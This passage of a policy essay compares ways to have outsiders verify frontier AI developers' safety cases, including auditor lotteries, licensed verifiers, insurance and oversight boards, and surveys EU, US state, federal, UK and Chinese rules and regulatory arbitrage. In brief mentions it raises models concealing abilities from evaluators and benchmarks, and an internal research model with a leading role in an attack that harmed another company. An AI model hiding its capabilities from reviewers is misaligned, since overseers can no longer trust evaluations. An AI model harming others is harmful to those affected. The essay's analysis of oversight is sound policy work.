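Random assignment prevents developers from choosing a lenient reviewer, and payment from a common pool means a reviewer doesn't lose income by displeasing a developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should fund such a pool.

Scholl objects that a lottery would remove the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing methods. Reviewers who get the same work whatever they do have little reason to develop better tests. But Gujarat's scheme combined a lottery with competition by paying auditors more for accuracy. An AI scheme could do something similar by giving more assignments to reviewers who catch more faults. To measure this, it could plant errors or have a second team repeat part of a review.

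A lottery also needs enough qualified reviewers. If only two organisations can assess whether a model is hiding its abilities, a developer can easily prepare for both. Reviewers need time to learn a developer's systems, so a new draw every year would waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields. For AI, it might be sensible to draw a lead reviewer for about three years, bar the developer from dismissing it during that time, and let it hire specialists. The law would have to guarantee the reviewer access, or developers could still punish a strict reviewer by cooperating less.

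### Competing verifiers with a government licence

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government approves to check developers against set standards or outcomes. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that governments set the goals of regulation and require companies to buy regulatory services from private providers, which compete to find better ways of meeting those goals. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops the model further and acknowledges that it will not work in all circumstances.

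The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version in which developers gain some legal protection by passing a review. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the main advantage is that separate organizations build the model, test it and set the standard. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have to test models with their own methods as well as examine paperwork. California passed a law on standards for IVOs in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire them.

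Scholl's main criticism is that developers would choose the fastest and cheapest IVO, so each IVO would offer the minimum the government accepts. He also notes that Fathom's version leaves out the private regulator's power, included in Hadfield and Clark's version, to impose serious penalties without dropping the client. An IVO without that power may have to choose between tolerating a fault and losing its income from the developer.

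Fathom could answer that an IVO can lose its licence if it fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets. Fathom also points to a federal draft from June 2026, under which IVOs would report violations to attorneys general, who could go to court. An IVO could then act on a fault without refusing certification, though it could still lose the contract for reporting a client.

The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO the least reason to be careful about catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose careless reviews raise a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. With five such developers, it would take 200 years on average for a catastrophe to reveal the carelessness. A government therefore has to inspect how IVOs work instead of waiting for the results.

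Fathom has moved partway towards its critics. It now thinks that checks on catastrophic risks should be mandatory, and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks on lesser harms. This is a significant concession because frontier safety cases are mainly about catastrophic risks. Government could assign the IVO for those risks and keep competition for the rest.

Developers' proposals also differ. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Fathom, Anthropic's accompanying framework includes licences, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest because developers would hire their own auditors, who would need no government licence and face no rules on financial independence.

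### Who audits the auditors?

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This nonprofit body sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, with standards that need government approval. Its inspectors could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reach the same conclusion. To make the body credible internationally, several governments could appoint members of its board, which would also need many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

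The original PCAOB did not remove the basic conflict of interest, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the act that created the PCAOB did not require it. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. A supervisor may also act too late. Scholl mentions that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments hesitate to put a large accounting firm out of business because so few would remain. There are even fewer qualified AI reviewers, so a threat to close one would be even less believable.

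A supervisor could still discourage auditor shopping by repeating randomly chosen reviews, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and publishing how many faults each auditor missed. Developers would then find it harder to pass off a lenient review as a strict one. This would work alongside any of the other arrangements.

### Insurance

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance. An IVO that misses a danger may lose its licence, but an insurer has to pay for the damage, so the insurer has a financial reason to hire a strict reviewer. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money. The Institute for Law & AI explains elsewhere that insurers also gain by making their clients safer, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims, which lets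 insurers attract customers with lower premiums.

Insurers may not know enough to do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that cannot price the risk because they cannot see how clients use and govern AI models, or whether promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify clients' security. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. Insurers that keep covering AI would still need reviewers.

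Insurers also have too little reason to pay for thorough reviews, because no insurer can cover the full losses from a catastrophe. Suppose a thorough review cuts the yearly probability of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. If the insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion, the review saves it $500,000 a year on average. If the disaster would cost society $1 trillion, the review is worth $500 million a year to society. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for one, though it might pay for an AAL-1 audit.

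Two proposals are meant to close this gap. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of harm beyond what a private insurer covers. Somebody would still have to estimate that risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making developers share liability for one another's disasters. They might then form a mutual insurance company, as many large American law firms have, and would have a reason to monitor each other. Competing developers know what to look for, but they may share an interest in keeping standards affordable and bad news private.

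Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most useful for the everyday risks of deploying and using AI, and less useful for the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models. That seems right, because an insurer can learn from thousands of small losses caused by faulty software agents but not from a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Review by government institutes

A government institute does not need a developer's money and can handle secrets about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models and publishes more about its methods and findings than most such bodies. The PIP case also gives some support to using government inspectors, who found what the paid reviewer had missed.

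But a government may want its own country's developers to succeed, or may cut an institute's budget when a finding is inconvenient. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an institute would depend on the developer for access unless the law guaranteed it. Supporters of IVOs hope to avoid political interference by using private reviewers, but Scholl doubts this works, because politicians can attack a private finding as easily as a public one.

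A government institute may be most useful as a second checker, repeating a sample of private reviews rather than examining every model. If the institute and a private reviewer disagreed, the developer, the public and the courts could compare the two accounts. The private reviewer could also still report its findings if the institute came under political pressure.

### Too few reviewers

All these arrangements need qualified people, and there are few of them. According to approximate figures that Brundage and colleagues collected in January 2026, METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart had much less. If Apollo is still about that size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are 30% to 40% of its staff.

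Brundage's think tank AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers started requiring audits. This shows how hard it is to raise money in this field from people with no stake in it, though it doesn't discredit AVERI's proposals. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding "brittle and unsustainable" and warns that small assessors can easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

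A levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, enough for several audits at the lowest estimated cost of AAL-2. Hiring auditors would take longer than raising the money. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and no ties to a developer. They also propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because a small nonprofit might otherwise refuse to review the most dangerous systems for fear of a lawsuit.

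A shortage of reviewers reduces the risk of auditor shopping because developers have few to choose from. But it also makes each reviewer harder to replace, which gives a government reason to tolerate poor work. If a new rule suddenly required many more audits, inexperienced firms would probably enter the market and compete on price, as they did in Gujarat. Repeat checks should therefore start when the requirement does. With ten major reviews a year, Gujarat's rate of 20% would mean repeating parts of only two.

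## What do current laws and agreements require?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires an outsider to verify a frontier developer's safety case. The rules that mention outsiders impose three different duties. A duty to disclose requires a developer to state whether outsiders took part in its risk assessments, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. A duty to use outsiders requires the developer to hire someone, but that person may examine very little. A duty of depth sets how much the outsider must examine, or what access and skill they must have.

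California and New York require developers to make disclosures. Illinois does too, and from 2028 it will also require them to use outside reviewers. The EU's code of practice sets some requirements for how thorough the review must be, but only for companies that sign it.

### The rules in one table

The three state laws define a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley (2026) gives these figures for Illinois, and the other two states use the same ones.

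| Regime | Trigger | What outsiders check | Reviewer, and who selects it | Depth | Published | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Compliance and risk, if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Up to the Commission | No set report | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
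| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same models, if the developer has signed | The model's systemic risks | Qualified evaluators; the developer | Minimum access and qualifications | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developer | Nothing compulsory | The developer, if it wants one | None | How far third parties took part | Up to $1 million per violation |
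| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | A developer seeks an assessment | Compliance with state law | Independent verifier or registered auditor; the developer | None compulsory | Registry of auditors | None for going without |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Nothing compulsory | The developer, if it wants one | None | How it uses third parties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
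| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developer | Compliance with the framework rules; internal controls | Independent auditor; the developer | "Generally accepted" auditing standards | Summary and redacted report | Civil penalties, sought by the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, audit (proposed) | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Compliance with the developer's own framework; internal controls | Independent auditor; the developer | "Generally accepted" auditing approaches | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
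| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Whether the risk measures are adequate | Licensed IVO; the developer | Federal minimum, at least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing it | Internal controls | External auditor; the company | None that binds | Nothing that binds | None |
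| United Kingdom | None in law | Unreleased models, by agreement | The AI Security Institute | Agreed case by case | Some findings | None |
| China | Public AI service able to influence opinion | Mainly content and data | The regulator, after an assessment by the provider or a firm it hires | Set by national standards | List of registered services | Warnings, suspension of the service |

### The EU: when a developer may skip outside evaluators

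The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks. Providers may do all of this testing themselves. The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. A developer that does not sign the code must show by other means that it complies.

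Appendix 3.5 of the chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Both Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describe two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, another model that has already been through the code's process. The developer must find no materially different routes to harm, no higher scores on relevant benchmarks beyond a negligible margin, and no known difference in design or safeguards that could raise the risk.
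2. The developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The "similarly safe" exception makes sense for a minor update, where a full outside evaluation would mostly repeat the last one. But the developer runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison, so it can skip outside evaluation based on evidence that no outsider has checked. The comparison will also miss any ability that the new model conceals from the benchmarks.

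The exception for failed searches reflects the shortage of evaluators. It also gives a developer some room to make a search fail, for example by offering too little access or too short a deadline for any serious evaluator to accept. The EU's AI Office can prevent this only if it checks the terms offered as well as the date of the call.

When evaluators do take part under the code, they need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. Signatories give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is deeper access than AAL-1 provides. But the evaluators' task is to test the model, and nobody has to ask them whether the developer's argument follows from the tests.

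People outside the AI Office may learn little about the results. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, and don't have to do so for a similarly safe model.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer cannot choose who carries out this check, and no American law in force provides an equivalent. However, the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so a developer cannot be sure that its model will be checked.

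### California and New York: a duty to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act will introduce similar rules on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

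Disclosure still has some value, because a customer or an insurer can see that one developer used four outside organisations and another used none. But a developer could truthfully report that specialists tested its model for biological risks without mentioning that they had only four days, which is how long SecureBio had to test Astra. Disclosure would be more useful if developers had to state how much time and access each outside organisation had and which claims it examined.

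Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an assessor or auditor. An earlier version of SB 813, which a California Assembly committee analysed, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Such a standard could specify how deep an assessment must go, but assessment against it would be voluntary.

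The two laws mainly help make reviewers available. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have rules on who may carry them out. A registry of auditors does not by itself show which audits a developer has commissioned, so a developer could still order several and publish the most favorable one. An expert group was due to report to the state in November 2026, but its advice does not change developers' duties unless the legislature or an agency acts on it.

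### Illinois: annual audits of compliance

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

Law firms describe the scope of Illinois's required audit differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the clause itself, which is narrower than either description and covers compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. The auditor checks whether the developer has the required kind of framework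 and follows it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the test is whether the developer has "substantially complied".

In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a check of compliance, not adequacy. Suppose the company in the biological example promises in its framework to test every model for dangerous knowledge before release. The auditor would look for records of the tests. If the testers used clumsy prompts, the company would still have kept its promise, and the audit could find no violation even though the third sub-claim of the safety case was false.

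The required depth of the audit is also vague. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no generally accepted standards yet. An auditor who borrowed the accountants' rules would still have to choose between limited and reasonable assurance. The first few auditors may end up setting the depth for later audits.

The rules on access and independence are more precise. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor,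 as plants did under Gujarat's old system, so it can look for a lenient one.

According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft also mentions a penalty of $1,000 a day for missing a yearly filing, and has several duties starting in January 2027 and only the audit in 2028. Cooley gives January 2028 as the date the whole law takes effect, but Carahsoft's dates fit better with the other firms' accounts, which give the later date only for the audit. Illinois developers will therefore probably have to disclose their use of outside evaluators for a year before any of them must hire an auditor.

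### The FRONTIER Act: a check of adequacy

The most demanding American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. Large developers would need a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to assess whether their framework, management and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO would report at least every six months and would also cover models used only internally.

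Several provisions address weaknesses that earlier reviews exposed:

- The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording first. Any material limit on access must appear in the report.
- If new information makes an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO has seven days to file a supplementary report.
- The government can order another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, much as engineers repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat.
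- Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask for a review, in which the government may read the full report in private.
- An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

The developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill sets up no common fund to pay for the work. It relies instead on licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want some protection of this kind, but it gives IVOs one less reason to be careful.

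The bill's definition of acceptable risk is its weakest part. Safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing 1,000 deaths, or 0.1 expected deaths a year, and its developer expects it to save ten lives a year through medical research. On a simple count of lives, the safeguards would pass, even though the chance of disaster would be 1,000 times the limit that Buhl and colleagues use for illustration. An IVO would have to judge the developer's forecasts of benefits as well as its safety case, and optimistic forecasts are hard to disprove before release.

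Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, the rules would not cover those models until Congress changed the law.

### Could federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the act targets.

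The bill's timing could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. If it became law on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing those rules at once, but developers would have until March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. Illinois's first audits, due to start in January 2028, would not happen. If the government took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, no developer would have to retain an IVO before late August 2028. Brundage's think tank AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

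The bill has not passed either chamber. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

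A rule that protects stricter state laws requires somebody to decide which law is stricter, and the answer can depend on the developer. Illinois would require an audit of a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $900 million on AI development in three years, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The reverse is true for a developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending.

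*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports two views on how to make AI rules consistent across states. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard in all 50 states, and that differing rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replies that Congress can provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. The argument about small businesses is weaker for frontier audits, since the Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Keith also reports criticism of a three-year limit on state laws. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June had such a limit, but the bill they introduced has no expiry date.

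President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. Neither measure is a statute, so developers should plan to follow state rules unless a court or Congress removes them.

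### The White House Accord, the UK and China

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and a company could claim to have kept it by hiring an auditor for a narrow review. The accord may still matter as a public commitment, since OpenAI tied its November agreements with outside assessors to it.

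No UK law requires frontier developers to submit to outside checks. Companies let the AI Security Institute test unreleased models voluntarily, and could refuse.

China requires a company to complete a security assessment before it offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. The company may assess the service itself or hire another firm, and must then register with the internet regulator, which can reject the registration. The state therefore reviews every such service before launch, which neither American nor EU law requires. But the assessment concentrates on prohibited content, training data and personal information, so a foreign government would learn little from it about whether the model could help with a biological attack.

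### Which rules set a depth?

Of the frontier safety rules now in effect, only the EU code sets requirements for how thorough an assessment must be, and these cover only model evaluations. The code specifies the evaluator's skills and what adequate access can include, so a signatory cannot comply by giving a friendly consultant brief access through an ordinary account. It does not specify what share of the safety case an outsider must verify. China's standards also prescribe how to assess a service, but they mainly cover content.

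The Illinois audit will have a fixed subject and a right of access, but no set depth of review. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, since the government would have to write minimum requirements for IVO assessments and approve each IVO's methods before licensing it, though the depth of those assessments would depend on the regulations. AAL-3 would require a reviewer to identify the claims a safety case depends on and verify each one, which none of these rules requires.

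### An invented developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $600 million has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and does business in California, New York and Illinois. It releases the model in the United States on 1 March 2027 and in the EU on 1 June.

On 1 March 2027, the developer must publish its framework and a transparency report, and state how far third parties took part in its assessments. It does not need an outside check, so if no third party took part, it can lawfully say so.

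By **1 June 2027**, independent evaluators must have assessed the model if the developer has signed the EU code, unless one of the two exceptions applies. AEF-1 says an evaluation often needs 20 business days, so the evaluators would have to start by 4 May. A 20-day public call for evaluators would have to open by 6 April, five weeks after the American release. The developer can't use the American release as the "similarly safe" model, because that release has not been through the code's process. A developer that has not signed the code must still evaluate the model and satisfy the Commission, but it can do the testing itself.

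The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, when Americans will have been using the model for ten months. The auditor's report will cover whether the developer followed its framework, and it could come well into 2028.

A signatory therefore needs one outside evaluation in 2027 and a yearly audit from 2028, while a company that has not signed needs only the audit. Neither has to let an outsider verify its whole safety case.

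The FRONTIER Act as introduced could reduce even this. At $600 million a year, the company's revenue over three years would be $1.8 billion, far below the $5 billion at which a developer needs an IVO. If it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time, a yearly federal audit would replace the Illinois one. If it had spent $900 million, it would lose the Illinois audit with no federal audit to replace it.

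The fines are small compared with the developer's revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals less than 15 hours of that revenue, and the EU's maximum would be about $18 million, or 11 days. Suppose a false statement about its testing would earn the developer $10 million, a check would expose the statement 80% of the time, and exposure would cancel the gain. Under the deterrence formula, a $1 million fine would require checking 114% of statements, which is impossible, while an $18 million fine would require checking about 45%. Losing customers would add to both penalties, but neither California nor New York requires outside checks that could expose the statement.

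## Would AI developers move to the most lenient regime?

A developer practises regulatory arbitrage when it changes which law it is under, for example by moving or by holding back a release. This differs from shopping for an auditor, where the developer picks a softer reviewer under the same law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that strict rules could backfire if AI companies moved their activities to places with looser ones. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses "regulatory flight" more narrowly, to mean organisations choosing not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules.

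A government that expects developers to leave may require weaker outside checks than it thinks necessary, even if no developer moves.

### The moves open to a developer

A country's rules can apply to a developer because the developer is based there, trains its model there, or sells the model there. Moving only its headquarters, only its training, or only its sales to another country would let the developer avoid just some of these rules.

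| Move | Rule it escapes | Rule that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate the company | One that depends on where the firm is | One that depends on where the model is sold |
| Train the model in another country | One that depends on where training happens | One that depends on where the firm is or where the model is sold |
| Make a foreign subsidiary legally responsible | One that depends on where the responsible firm is | One that depends on where the model is sold |
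| Delay or withhold a release | One that depends on where the model is sold | One that depends on the firm or the training |
| Keep the model for internal use | One that begins with a sale or release | One that covers training or internal use |
| Stay just under a trigger | Any rule with that trigger | Rules with a lower trigger or a different one |
| Decline a voluntary code | The code | The law behind the code |

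Moving outside the EU does little to help a developer avoid the EU's AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a catalogue of ways to avoid the Act, quotes a passage that extends it to providers outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. It also describes how a company might get around this, by having a person outside the EU turn the system's output into a decision and then arguing that only the human decision reached Europe. This might work for a tool that ranks job applicants, but is unlikely to work for a chatbot that Europeans use directly.

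Keeping a model internal is a less certain way to avoid regulation. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. She cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, in which a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role. A rule that applied only after release would not have covered that model, even though the model harmed another company.

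Regimes differ in what triggers their rules, so a developer can avoid one regime's rules while still being subject to another's. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is at nine times the EU's threshold but just under the one in California, New York and Illinois. Pre-training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this could cause serious problems for laws that rely on it.

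Release dates can matter as well. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Providers of models released from 2 August 2025 onward had to comply from the start. A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 therefore had a reason to release it quickly.

### When does leaving pay?

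A simple rule predicts when a developer will leave or avoid a regime. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, V the yearly profit the developer would lose by giving up the market, and M the cost of moving, spread over several years. Leaving pays if:

C > V + M

Suppose a check and everything it requires cost a developer $20 million a year. All the figures here are invented.

| | Large market | Small market |
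|---|---|---|
| Profit lost by leaving (V) | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of moving (M) | $20 million | $4 million |
| Highest compliance cost worth paying (V + M) | $2.02 billion | $14 million |
| Actual compliance cost (C) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Decision | Stay | Leave |

Compliance in the large market would have to become about 100 times as expensive before a developer would profit from leaving. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most thorough audits on their scale would cost several million dollars a year, so auditors' fees alone would not drive a developer out of a market like this.

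Delays can cost a developer more than fees. If a check holds up a yearly release by eight weeks and the developer never recovers the lost sales, it loses about 15% of a year's profit from the large market, or $308 million. That loss is still too small to justify leaving. But if a developer earning $5 billion a year worldwide held back the release everywhere, it would lose about $770 million, so it would rather launch elsewhere first. A strict check before release is therefore much more likely to delay a launch in a large market than to make the developer leave.

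The calculation changes if the rule applies only to companies based in the country. The developer can then move abroad and keep its customers, so V is zero and the size of the market no longer matters. Moving the researchers and offices might cost $100 million a year over five years, far more than the $20 million expense it would avoid. But if the rule depends on the company's registered address, the developer would escape it by making a foreign subsidiary the legal provider, which might cost only $1 million a year.

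A small country has less bargaining power. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, raises the concern that developers could leave the UK to avoid regulation because its market is relatively small. But C is only the extra cost of complying with one more regime. If the small country in the example accepted the check already done for the large one, and the paperwork cost $1 million, the developer would stay.

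The rule leaves out reputation, government contracts and the managers' own views on safety. It also treats C as known, although a company facing a new law often can't tell what the regulator will demand.

### Banks that can choose their supervisor

American banks have long been able to choose a more lenient regulator, as people fear AI developers will do. A commercial bank can take a national charter and be supervised by a federal agency, or take a state charter and be supervised by a state banking department and a different federal agency. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, criticised the system for encouraging a "competition for laxity" among supervisors. Its defenders say the competition removes unnecessary rules and protects banks from a tyrannical supervisor.

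Banks do switch charters. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back again between 1996 and 2010. Earlier studies by Rosen and by Rezende suggest that banks look for softer supervisors by changing charters, merging or relocating. But banks also choose charters for reasons unrelated to lenient supervision. Small banks tend to prefer state charters because the fees are lower and the applications simpler, while banks that want branches in many states tend to prefer national ones.

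This makes leniency hard to measure. If banks under one supervisor get better ratings, the supervisor may be lenient, or sounder banks may have chosen it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. After a 1994 law, these examiners took turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size, and the banks did not choose whose turn it was.

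Federal and state examiners used the same rules and rated banks on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who raised ratings more often and partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also tidied up their accounts before federal inspections, so the true difference may be larger.

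The federal inspections led banks to hold more capital and report more bad loans, and their profits fell. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were more likely to fail later. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, since state examiners were also more lenient where the local economy was weak. The published 2014 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, which is more cautious than the 2013 draft.

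Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of state examiners' leniency than anything else they tested. They found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks, but state agencies did have less money and fewer skilled staff. An AI regulator could face similar economic pressure and a similar lack of resources. A state that depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue has a reason to accept a weak safety case, and its officials may not have the expertise to recognize the weaknesses.

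The study is stronger evidence of uneven enforcement than of banks moving to exploit it. Banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to the gap between its examiners and the federal ones. But among banks in the main sample, moves and charter switches were few and unrelated to which examiner was in charge at the time. These were mostly small local banks, whereas a frontier developer has more money for lawyers but usually also more to lose by giving up a market.

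### Polluting factories and the Brussels effect

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules drive factories to "pollution havens", countries with laxer rules. Early studies mostly compared places at a single time and found little effect. Later ones, which followed industries over several years, more often found that some production shifted abroad as pollution control became more expensive. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that dirty industry in general moves to wherever the rules are weakest. Pollution control is a small part of most factories' costs, and plants such as steelworks are expensive to move.

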